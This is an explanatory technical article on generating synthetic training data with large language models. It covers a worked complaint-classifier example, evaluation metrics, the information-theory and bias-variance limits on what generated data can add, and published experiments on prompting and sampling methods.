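# Synthetic data generation with large language models: prompting methods, quality risks and effects on generalisation

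## What synthetic training data is and where it is used

Synthetic training data is text that a model has written or rewritten and developers use to train a model. It replaces text or labels that people would otherwise have to supply. Most of it now comes from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A developer describes the wanted examples in plain words, the model generates thousands of them, and the developer trains another model on them, or sometimes the same one. The uses range from training small classifiers that sort customer messages to the first round of training for chatbots themselves. The practice works if a model trained on generated data does better on real data it has not seen.

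A language model is a program that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. The probabilities come from pretraining, a long run of next-token prediction on enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a particular purpose. Both change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the finished model to continue. It can hold instructions, documents or examples, and it does not change the parameters.

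The generator, which many papers call the teacher, is the language model that writes the data, and the student is the model trained on it. A seed is real material in the prompt, such as an example or a document, that steers the writing. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), presents the process as a loop in which a generator writes data from seeds, a filter removes poor output, and the rest trains a student, which may become the generator for another round. Repeated rounds risk model collapse, a gradual loss of rare content and accuracy.

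### A complaint classifier from start to finish

Suppose a support team wants software that sorts incoming complaints into billing, delivery and safety, so that safety complaints reach a person immediately. Staff have marked each of 30 real messages with its class, called a label. The labelled examples a model learns from are its training set. This one is very small and unbalanced, with 25 messages about billing, three about delivery and two about safety.

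The team writes a prompt containing a description of one class, a few of the real messages as seeds, and an instruction to write ten new complaints of that class in different tones and lengths. This is few-shot generation; without the real messages, it would be zero-shot generation. Because the prompt names the class, every new message comes with a label. The team runs variations of the prompt until it has 1,000 messages per class, 3,000 in all.

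Not all of them will be good. Some will be near-copies of one another, which lowers the diversity of the set. Some "delivery" complaints will really be about a refund, which lowers its correctness, the share of examples whose label fits the text. The team removes what it can catch and fine-tunes a small student on the rest, together with the 30 real messages. (The large generator could sort the complaints itself, but a small student costs far less to run on every message that comes in.)

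Staff then label 200 more real messages as a test set and keep them out of both the prompt and the training data. The test messages have to be real because a student might do very well on new messages from the generator just by learning patterns that don't appear in customers' messages. The important comparison is between this student and a second one trained only on the 30 real messages.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test messages that get the right label. It can mislead badly when one class dominates. Say the 200 test messages contain 180 about billing, 12 about delivery and 8 about safety, and compare two students:

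| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Billing messages labelled correctly (of 180) | 180 | 165 |
| Delivery messages labelled correctly (of 12) | 0 | 9 |
| Safety messages labelled correctly (of 8) | 0 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for billing / delivery / safety | 0.95 / 0 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.62 / 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Student A gives every message the label "billing". It is useless, and its accuracy is 90%. Macro-F1 exposes it. For each class, precision is the share of messages given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of messages deserving the label that get it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so that eight safety messages weigh as much as 180 billing ones. Student B puts the safety label on 13 messages and is right about six. Its precision for safety is 6/13,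 its recall 6/8 and its F1 0.57. (Student A never uses the label, and by convention its F1 there is zero.)

Generalisation is good performance on real data from outside the training set. Test messages from the same inbox and the same months as the 30 originals are in-distribution, meaning they are new but similar to the originals. Messages from a year later, or from a country the company has just entered, are out-of-distribution. A student can do well on in-distribution messages and poorly on out-of-distribution ones.

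Synthetic data has been used to improve machine translation. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) added 3.6 million partly synthetic sentence pairs to the training data of an English–German system. On news, the kind of text the added sentences came from, the system's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches human translations, rose from 22.8 to 25.7. On transcripts of TED talks, it rose about half as much, from 24.0 to 25.5. A short further round of training on synthetic pairs made from talks raised the TED score to 26.7, while the same step with human-translated talks raised it to 28.4.

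The complaint classifier also has a close real counterpart. In *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues at IBM Research (2019) used customer-support messages to a telecoms company, sorted into 87 classes, and kept only five training messages per class. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on these, had it write new messages for each class, and discarded any that a classifier trained on the originals did not confidently place in the intended class. Accuracy on real messages rose from 67.2% to 68.6% with BERT, the strongest of their three classifiers. On a set of flight enquiries, the same method raised BERT's accuracy from 53.3% to 75.7%. This second result needs some care because most of the flight enquiries belong to a single class. The gain could come mainly from that class, and macro-F1 would have shown whether it did.

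### Three settings

A classifier like this can be trained on a small task dataset, which has hundreds or thousands of labelled examples for one narrow job. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) generates such datasets, by default with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For classification, it uses them to train RoBERTa-base, a model hundreds of times smaller. The tasks include sorting news stories by topic and finding drug interactions in medical text. Scoring is easy because each test item has a known label.

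Instruction data has a broader purpose, which is to help turn a pretrained model into an assistant. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. *TaP* (2025) describes the usual training sequence as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses, and then training on judgments about which responses are better. Instruction data is used in the second step. One item might ask for a one-sentence summary of a complaint and supply a good summary. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) extends Dolly-15K, a public instruction dataset, with output from generators that range from about 5 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. Testing a student model is harder here than counting correct labels, because many different responses to an instruction can be good.

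The third use is pretraining text, which is measured in trillions of tokens and needs no labels because the model learns by predicting the next token. The main method is rephrasing, in which a prompt asks a generator to rewrite a real document in another form and keep its content. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) turned web pages into tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions, tables with a question attached, and mathematical word problems with worked solutions. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset from NVIDIA, contrast rephrasing with asking a model to write new textbooks or stories. A generator that rephrases can be smaller and cheaper because it takes the facts from the document instead of having to supply them itself.

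Because of that difference, results from one setting may not hold in another. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with one billion parameters was generally large enough for rewriting web pages, but a model of that size may not be able to write 3,000 convincing complaints from a short description, with no source document to draw on. The categories also overlap. Nearly 17% of the pretraining corpus for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, consists of worked solutions to problems with the reasoning spelled out, which resemble instruction data much more than web pages.

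### Why people generate data

Developers most often use synthetic data because real data is scarce. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues describe chatbot developers who start with two, three or five examples per class, and sometimes with none. For large-scale training, van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a projection that models will have used the entire stock of public human text by about 2028. Much web text is also of poor quality, and Su and colleagues note that strict quality filters remove around 90% of web text. Developers can train on the remaining documents repeatedly, but the benefit shrinks after about four passes. Rephrasing those documents gives developers new wording to train on instead.

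Cost is another reason to use synthetic data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert labels are expensive and hard to scale, and that a model learns little from annotators' feedback once it matches them in a field. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 AI practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI. One practitioner had produced expert-level mathematics and science data without recruiting any mathematicians or scientists. Another compared automated attacks on a model for safety testing with manual ones, where a security expert could spend 45 minutes on a single example.

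Privacy is a more doubtful reason. A practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that the company had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but did not have to delete a synthetic version. Interviewees conceded that the law here is unclear, and the technical protection is uncertain too. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, warn that simply rewording private text gives poor protection against membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular text was among the originals. This is a concern for the support team, because its prompt contains real complaints, perhaps with names and addresses, and the generator may repeat them.

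The last common reason for generating data is to balance classes. Real data is often imbalanced, and a generator will write as many safety complaints as the team requests. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues attribute their large gain on flight enquiries partly to balancing, but their training set already had five examples per class, so imbalance in the training data cannot fully explain the gain. Having the same number of examples in each class also does not guarantee that each is covered equally well. A thousand safety complaints generated from two real ones may repeat the same few hazards, and several practitioners in the interview study said that generated data depicted small groups of people inaccurately. Kapania and colleagues report more generally that the hoped-for benefits did not always appear, though their interviews record why people generate data and do not test whether it helps.

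### A short history

Synthetic training data predates fluent language models. In 2015 Sennrich and colleagues had too few human-translated sentence pairs but plenty of German text, so they ran German sentences through a German-to-English translator and trained an English-to-German system on the resulting pairs. Only the English input was synthetic, so the system still learned to write German from genuine text. This method, called back-translation, improved news translation between English and German by 2.8 to 3.7 BLEU. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) used hundreds of millions of back-translated sentences.

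Around 2020, researchers were fine-tuning generators on small labelled datasets, as the IBM group did with GPT-2. This became expensive as models grew, and *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) describes the alternative of putting a few real examples in a prompt without changing the model's parameters. In *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, Schick and Schütze (2021) used no labelled examples. They prompted a version of GPT-2 to generate pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, are somewhat similar, or concern completely different topics, then trained a much smaller model on the pairs to judge similarity.

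Instruction data followed with *Self-Instruct* (2022), which starts from 175 human-written tasks and prompts a model for new ones. Rephrasing reached trillion-token scale in 2024, when Su and colleagues released a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion were synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes another 2.1 trillion tokens made by rephrasing web text of medium to high quality, and the training data for *K2-Horizon* includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

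## Deciding whether generated examples can help

A generated dataset depends only on the generator's parameters, its prompt, chance, and any filter used to discard some of the text. So it isn't obvious how a student model could learn anything new about real complaints from generated ones.

### Where new information can come from

Information theory has an exact form of this puzzle, called the data processing inequality. Let X be the real task, D the data a developer has about it, and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If training draws on nothing related to X except D, then

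I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Processing data can preserve or lose information about the task, but cannot add any. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply this to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output, and conclude that each round can at best preserve what the model knows. They observed a decline in a model that judged whether responses met a user's requirements. As they repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments, it accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same.

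Improvement becomes possible when another signal, S, enters the process. The limit then rises to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), where the second term is the information about the task that S adds to D. For the support team, D is the 30 real messages, and the most important outside signal is what the generator learned in pretraining. A large model may have learned that an overheating battery is a safety problem, even if neither of the two real safety complaints mentions batteries, while a small student may not have. Seeds can also provide new information to the student if it doesn't train on them directly. Selection is a third possible signal. For example, a program that runs generated code and discards whatever fails adds information about which examples are correct, which the generator may not have had.

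The last possibility is that the generated text contains nothing new but is easier to learn from. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules alone. In principle the rules determine what good play is, but no real learner can see it directly from them. Similarly, a worked solution follows from the problem, but a student may still need to see the steps. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They caution that a high value does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

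A generator trained only on the student's own real data adds no outside knowledge, but it can still help a little. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained generators on short simulations of molecules. With added synthetic data, 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation gave estimates about as accurate as 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds without it. Beyond a certain amount, more synthetic data stopped helping. Such gains probably come from regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

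*An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (El Emam, 2026) included a control that helps to separate these explanations. The study used 13 health datasets, cut down to 50 or 350 records, and seven generators, three of them language models. For the best classifier, repeating randomly chosen real records worked about as well as adding generated ones. Repeated records contain no new information, so what the generators had learned beforehand cannot explain much of the gain. However, the data were tables of patient records, and a language model has probably learned more about how customers complain than about the columns of a hospital database. The support team could easily run the same control on text by training another student on copies of its 30 messages.

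### Bias, variance and the amount of real data

Generated examples usually differ systematically from real ones, but they can still be useful, depending on how much real data there is.

Suppose the team wants to estimate one number, such as the average length of a complaint, in units that give individual complaints a variance of 1. The average of n real complaints is correct in expectation, but chance gives it an expected squared error of 1/n. The team can also generate as many complaints as it likes, which removes the chance error. Unfortunately the generator writes complaints that are too long by 0.2 on average, so the synthetic estimate always has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. If the team gives the synthetic estimate weight w and the real one weight 1 − w, the expected squared error is

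(1 − w)²/n + 0.04w²

and it is smallest when

w = (1/n) / (1/n + 0.04)

| Real examples | Best weight on synthetic | Error, real only | Error, synthetic only | Error, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.00098 |

With an equally good generator, adding synthetic data halves the error when there are 25 real complaints but reduces it by about 2% when there are 1,000. In the latter case, relying on the synthetic data alone makes the error forty times worse.

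Developers often pool real and synthetic data, so that every example counts equally and the weight on synthetic data grows with its quantity. In the case with 25 real complaints, and synthetic ones that vary as much as real ones, the best number to add is 25, which lowers the error from 0.04 to 0.03. Adding 1,000 instead lowers it only to 0.039.

In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) showed more generally that when estimating averages like this one, extra data with the ideal weight always reduces the expected error, even if it comes from an unrelated source, although the reduction may be tiny. They also trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews from one website plus reviews from other websites. When all reviews counted equally, adding more outside reviews could make the classifier worse, while weighted training kept improving.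 The outside reviews were real, so this experiment tested the weighting, not generated text. The ideal weight depends on the bias, which nobody knows in advance, so a developer has to try several weights and compare the results on real examples kept out of training.

Bias in generated text can be much harder to spot than excess length. In *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 yes-or-no questions about passages, with a different topic in each prompt. A student model trained on them scored an F1 of only 0.19 on real questions, against 0.77 for one trained on 1,000 real examples. Of the generated questions, 230 contained words such as "only" or "not", which tended to give away that the answer was no. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the questions in the style of web searches, and the student's score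 rose to 0.77. They concluded that the student had relied on those words. But 208 of the rewritten questions still contained them, so some other difference in wording probably mattered more.

In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026) derived the best ratio of synthetic to real data for a broader class of models. The best number of synthetic examples rises with the noise in the real data and falls as the generator becomes less accurate. It grows more slowly than the number of real examples N, roughly as N to the power 0.75 or a little more, so sixteen times as much real data calls for about eight times as much synthetic data.

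Shidani and colleagues' experiments use small photographs and brain scans, not text. In the main experiment, the student learned to mark multiple sclerosis lesions from 100 real scans. Its error fell and then rose as they added synthetic scans, and was lowest at about two synthetic scans for each real one. This ratio may not carry over to other problems. They report that their formula gives 1.96 with the original pixel values and 0.12 after normalisation, a routine rescaling of the data. They had also trained the generator on the remaining real scans from the same source, which the student did not train on.

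Text classifiers may do best with a different mix. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* describes experiments from 2025 that added GPT-4o's output to open-ended answers that people had coded. Four synthetic examples to each human-coded one worked best. A later section covers ratios for pretraining.

### Ten classification tasks in 2023

The size of the bias depends heavily on the task. In an early and influential comparison, *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 examples per label for each of ten classification datasets, once zero-shot and once few-shot. They fine-tuned two small students, BERT and RoBERTa, on real data or on one of the synthetic sets. For each task, they kept all training sets the same size and tested every student on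 real text.

The researchers suspected that it would be harder to generate data for subjective tasks. To rank the tasks, they showed 54 crowd workers pairs of tasks and asked which was more objective. News topics ranked as the most objective, and humour, sarcasm and irony were in the more subjective group. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent and the difference from real data in percentage points, recalculated from the scores.

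| Task | Student | Real data | Zero-shot synthetic | Few-shot synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | BERT | 95.3 | 89.3 (−6.0) | 91.5 (−3.8) |
| News topics | RoBERTa | 94.6 | 88.6 (−6.0) | 92.9 (−1.7) |
| Humour | BERT | 97.0 | 56.0 (−41.0) | 86.9 (−10.1) |
| Humour | RoBERTa | 96.7 | 54.9 (−41.8) | 84.0 (−12.7) |
| Sarcasm | BERT | 89.9 | 51.1 (−38.8) | 63.6 (−26.3) |
| Sarcasm | RoBERTa | 91.8 | 54.3 (−37.5) | 61.5 (−30.3) |
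| Irony | BERT | 72.2 | 63.4 (−8.8) | 81.5 (+9.3) |
| Irony | RoBERTa | 74.0 | 57.8 (−16.2) | 83.3 (+9.3) |

The published table lists RoBERTa's loss on film reviews with few-shot synthetic data as 1.6 points, but it should be 6.6, because the score fell from 89.0 with real data to 82.4. Correcting this raises RoBERTa's mean loss with few-shot data from the reported 6.7 points to about 7.2.

Overall, the results fit the subjectivity hypothesis. With zero-shot data, BERT lost an average of 5.5 points on the four most objective tasks and 27.4 on the other six. On most tasks, models trained on zero-shot data also did better on texts whose labels people agreed on.

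Subjectivity is probably only part of the explanation. All the "sarcastic" headlines in the sarcasm dataset came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and all the others came from HuffPost. A student trained on real headlines could score well by learning each publication's style, but a prompt that simply requests sarcasm gives the generator no cue to reproduce those styles. The humour results also suggest that the generator lacked information about the dataset, because including a few real examples in each prompt cut BERT's loss from 41 points to 10.

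Irony is the exception, because few-shot synthetic data beat real data with both student models. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are good at creative writing with few formal constraints, such as ironic tweets, but they did not test this explanation.

A comparison in the paper's appendix is more useful for deciding whether to generate data. The few-shot prompts drew their examples from a pool containing a tenth of the real training data, and the researchers also trained student models directly on that pool. For BERT, the real pool beat the synthetic data made from it on seven of the ten tasks. On humour, the pool scored 94.8 and the synthetic data 86.9. Irony was an exception, with 67.3 for the pool and 81.5 for the synthetic data. Combining the two beat the pool alone on five tasks. The pools were not always small, and the one for humour held 16,000 texts.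 "Few-shot" describes the number of examples in one prompt, so a whole synthetic dataset may draw on far more.

### What stronger generators have changed

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the choice of generator made little difference on most tasks in the same study. On news topics, for example, BERT scored 86.5 when trained on zero-shot data from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and 89.3 when trained on data from GPT-3.5.

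Later work found larger differences between generators on tasks with many classes. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025) generated training data in eight languages with GPT-4 and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, then trained simple classifiers on each model's data separately. When the task was sorting tweets by sentiment, accuracy was 50% with GPT-4's data and 51% with the 7-billion-parameter model's. When it was sorting voice assistant commands into 60 intents, accuracy was 53% with GPT-4's data and 40% with the smaller model's. A plausible reason is that nearly any fluent model can write a positive tweet, but keeping 60 similar intents distinct takes a better one.

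Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write examples in 11 languages for sentiment, topic and intent classification. Averaged over the tasks, student models needed as few as 50 synthetic examples to classify more accurately than the generator. With the full synthetic sets, fine-tuned students beat it by about 13 points in languages with little training text, such as Welsh and Telugu, and by 5 or 6 points in English and German. The comparison somewhat favours the students, because the generator had ten real examples in its prompt when writing the data but none when classifying.

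Stronger generators have not removed the advantage of human data in these experiments. Pecher and colleagues found that synthetic examples could do about as well as human-labelled ones when there were very few of either. As the sets grew, the benefit of synthetic data soon levelled off, while human-labelled data continued to help. They attribute this to the lower diversity of the generated text. The generators in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps may well be smaller with current models.

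### Labelling real text, prompting directly or paying people

Generating examples should also help more than other uses of the same effort. The support team's inbox probably holds thousands of unlabelled complaints, and the team could ask a language model to label those. The text would then be real, so the wording would have no bias from generation, and the only errors would be in the labels.

The scores that Li, Bonatti and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 give some idea of when this would work. On sentences from film reviews, the model reached an F1 of 0.96, while student models trained on sentences it generated averaged 0.85. Using the model to label real sentences looks like the better choice there, because nearly all its labels would be correct. On tweets sorted by emotion, the model scored only 0.30, while student models trained on its generated tweets scored 0.40. Generation looks better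 here, and the reason may be that writing an angry tweet on request is easier than recognising the emotion in someone else's. This is only an inference from the scores, because the experiment did not train student models on real text labelled by GPT-3.5.

The support team could also skip the student and prompt the large model with every incoming message, though this costs more to run. Vajjala and Shimangaud found that GPT-4, with no examples, outperformed a classifier trained on the full human-labelled set on sentiment. On their other three tasks, the classifier trained on the full human data did better. Compared with classifiers trained only on synthetic data, GPT-4 was clearly ahead on sentiment, about level on sorting Bible verses by topic, and slightly behind on sorting assistant commands into 18 broad domains. The team can test direct prompting in minutes by running the large model on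 its 200 test messages. A poor result would not rule out using the model to generate data, as the emotion scores show.

The third alternative is to pay people for a few hundred more examples. Vajjala and Shimangaud also trained classifiers on ten real examples per class, or 30 to 600 in total, depending on the task. These classifiers beat GPT-4 by more than five points on Bible verses and on the 18 domains, and matched it on the 60 intents, but they did not help with sentiment.

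In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) measured the value of human examples by gradually replacing them with synthetic ones while keeping the training set the same size. They used four datasets for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic examples from the same texts, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced the student's performance only a little, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. In training sets of 5,000, including 125 human examples instead of none reliably improved the student. The pattern held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the data. When the test questions came from a different dataset, however, performance fell steadily as the synthetic share rose.

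Synthetic data helps less when more real data is available. Li, Bonatti and colleagues found that adding synthetic data to 100 real examples improved results by 3% to 26% on their six tasks. With 1,000 real examples, only four tasks improved, all by less than 5%. We would expect this from the bias-variance example.

Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples it would take to match the gain from 200 human ones:

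| Dataset | Mean estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 17,671 | 16,905 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 17,333 | 6,006 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions about children's stories) | 281,951 | 36,901 |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia topics) | 1,155 | 237 |

The largest figures come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and Ashok and May advise against taking them literally, but they allow a rough cost comparison. On WANLI, 17,671 synthetic examples replace 200 human ones, or about 88 for each, so human examples are the cheaper way to improve as long as one costs less than 88 times as much as a synthetic one. (The paper gives a ratio of 73 and states it the wrong way round.) Li, Bonatti and colleagues cite an estimate that human labels for 3,000 film-review sentences cost $221 to $300, while generating the same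 number with GPT-3 costs $14.37. At those prices a human example costs 15 to 21 times as much as a synthetic one, so human examples would be cheaper on WANLI. Generating would be cheaper on FEVER, where the median estimate is little more than one synthetic example for each human one.

At the estimated speed, the support team could label 200 more complaints in a little over an hour, but only about 13 would be about safety if the inbox has the same mix as the first 30 messages. Generated examples are therefore likely to be more useful for the safety class than for billing, which already has 25 real messages.

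## Prompting for labelled examples with few or no real ones

The support team has only two real safety complaints, but it can easily describe what a safety complaint is. Zero-shot generation needs only that description. Later methods build on a simple version of zero-shot generation from 2022.

### Generating from a description alone

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZeroGen*, generated entire training sets without any labelled examples. Their method picks a label y at random, with each of the k classes equally likely:

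y ~ Uniform(y₁, …, y_k)

It then puts the label into a prompt T(y) and samples a text x from the generator P:

x ~ P( · | T(y))

The text and the label together make one training example. For film reviews, the prompt was *The movie review in positive sentiment is: "*, or the same with "negative". It ended with an open quotation mark because these generators could only continue text, and a closing mark showed where the review ended. The researchers discarded texts without a closing mark, along with very short and very long texts, and trained a small student model on the rest.

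For tasks that involve two pieces of text, such as a passage and a question, the method works in two steps: it takes a passage from an unlabelled collection, then puts the passage and the label into a prompt and samples the question. For question answering, a program first marks names, dates and similar items in the passage. The method picks one as the answer, and the generator writes a question to match. Two steps can help with single texts too. When the generator made up a film title first and then reviewed that film, the student's accuracy on the IMDb film review dataset rose from 81.8% to 83.4%.

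Three sizes of GPT-2 each generated 200,000 examples per task. The two students were DistilBERT, a small pretrained model with 66 million parameters, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, with about 7 million parameters and no pretraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the largest generator, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

| Dataset (human-labelled examples) | GPT-2 XL prompted directly | DistilBERT, synthetic data | DistilBERT, human data | LSTM, synthetic data | LSTM, human data |
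|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews (25,000) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 87.2 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews (about 7,000) | 89.2 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| QNLI, whether a passage answers a question (105,000) | 60.6 | 71.2 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 69.0 |
| RTE, whether one sentence follows from another (2,500) | 57.0 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 58.9 | 54.9 |
| SQuAD, finding answers in a passage (87,000) | 4.6 | 25.5 | 76.3 | 12.4 | 41.9 |
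| AdversarialQA, harder questions of the same kind (30,000) | 2.1 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Across the three generators and six datasets, DistilBERT trained on synthetic data beat direct prompting of the generator in 15 of 18 comparisons. Synthetic data beat human data only on the two smallest datasets, RTE and SST-2, and on SST-2 only with the LSTM. The RTE win doesn't mean much either, since guessing would score about 50%. On SQuAD, synthetic data was far behind human data.

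These scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers wrote several prompts for each task and reported the best one, which nobody can identify without labelled real examples. *ProGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, averaged over several prompts instead. With 100,000 synthetic examples, DistilBERT's average scores were 80.4% on IMDb and 82.8% on SST-2, down from 84.3% and 87.3%.

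Small changes in wording had large effects. Shortening the prompt to *The positive movie review is "* lowered the student's accuracy on SST-2 from 86.2% to 77.1%. Direct prompting was even more sensitive, and a similar change lowered its accuracy by 17 points. With the same prompts, a much larger generator, the 175-billion-parameter OPT, improved the SQuAD score to 33.3% but lowered the IMDb score to 80.0% and the QNLI score to 53.0%. Current generators follow instructions and are probably less sensitive to phrasing, but trying several prompts is still worthwhile.

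### How the generator picks each token

The prompt sets the probabilities of the next token, and a sampling rule selects the token. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. All variety then has to come from changing the prompt.

Temperature sampling picks at random after reshaping the probabilities. If the model gives token i a raw score uᵢ, its probability at temperature t is

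pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a complaint begins "My parcel arrived" and only five tokens can follow:

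| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| damaged | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| empty | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.18 |
| today | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, after studying how GPT-2 fails with other decoding methods. When they searched for the most probable text, the output fell into loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. When they sampled from the full probabilities, the output became incoherent, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together come up often. Sampling from a fixed number of top tokens, k, is a crude remedy, since sometimes hundreds of tokens are reasonable and sometimes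 only one or two are. Nucleus sampling adjusts the number of candidate tokens accordingly.

### Diversity against correctness

Ye and colleagues compared sampling rules on both diversity and correctness in the ZeroGen experiments.

They measured diversity with self-BLEU. BLEU, the translation score, counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU takes 1,000 generated texts, scores each against the other 999, and averages the results, so a high value means the texts are very alike. For correctness, they trained a large classifier on human-labelled data and counted how often its predictions for the generated texts matched the intended labels. The last column for each dataset is DistilBERT's accuracy on real data.

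| Sampling rule | IMDb: self-BLEU | IMDb: correct | IMDb: student | QNLI: self-BLEU | QNLI: correct | QNLI: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.92 | 99.7% | 74.4% | 0.54 | 83.2% | 63.6% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 79.5% | 0.28 | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.25 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| Top-k, k = 80 | 0.20 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 0.12 | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.15 | 82.5% | 83.4% | 0.11 | 63.4% | 70.6% |
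| Human-written data | 0.30 | 92.4% | – | 0.14 | 93.0% | – |

More randomness made the texts more varied but the labels less reliable. Greedy decoding produced the most correct data but the worst student models on both datasets. Otherwise, the best setting depended on the task. A lot of randomness did little harm with film reviews, while QNLI and SQuAD did best with top-k sampling with k = 5. Correctness on SQuAD was low throughout, ranging from 31% with greedy decoding down to 13% with nucleus sampling. The researchers suggest that questions are harder to get right because they have to fit both a passage and an answer.

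The classifier gave greedy reviews higher correctness scores than human-written ones, probably because blunt, repetitive reviews are easy to classify. Four human judges rated 100 IMDb reviews per setting and found 91% correct with greedy decoding, 81% with nucleus sampling and 72% with k = 40, whereas the classifier scored k = 40 above nucleus sampling. A low self-BLEU isn't always good either, because nucleus sampling produced reviews that were less alike than real ones, and some of that variety may be noise.

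Later results on temperature are less clear. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* compared temperatures from 0.3 to 1 for generating extra answers to open-ended questions. Low temperatures gave steadier gains that ran out sooner. The best result came at a temperature of 0.5, which raised AUC from 0.744 to 0.774, though the difference was probably not statistically significant. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) notes that even very random sampling often produces texts with little diversity when the aim is to resemble existing data. Temperature alone is therefore unlikely to turn the support team's two battery complaints into a wide range of hazards.

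### Putting real examples in the prompt

In the ten-task comparison by Li, Zhu and colleagues, BERT's macro-F1 was on average 10.6 points higher when it was trained on few-shot rather than zero-shot synthetic data. For each text they generated, they drew a fresh random set of a few examples and prompted the model to imitate them, not merely modify or rewrite them. Without this instruction, a generator may copy an example complaint and change only the product name, which adds little to the training set.

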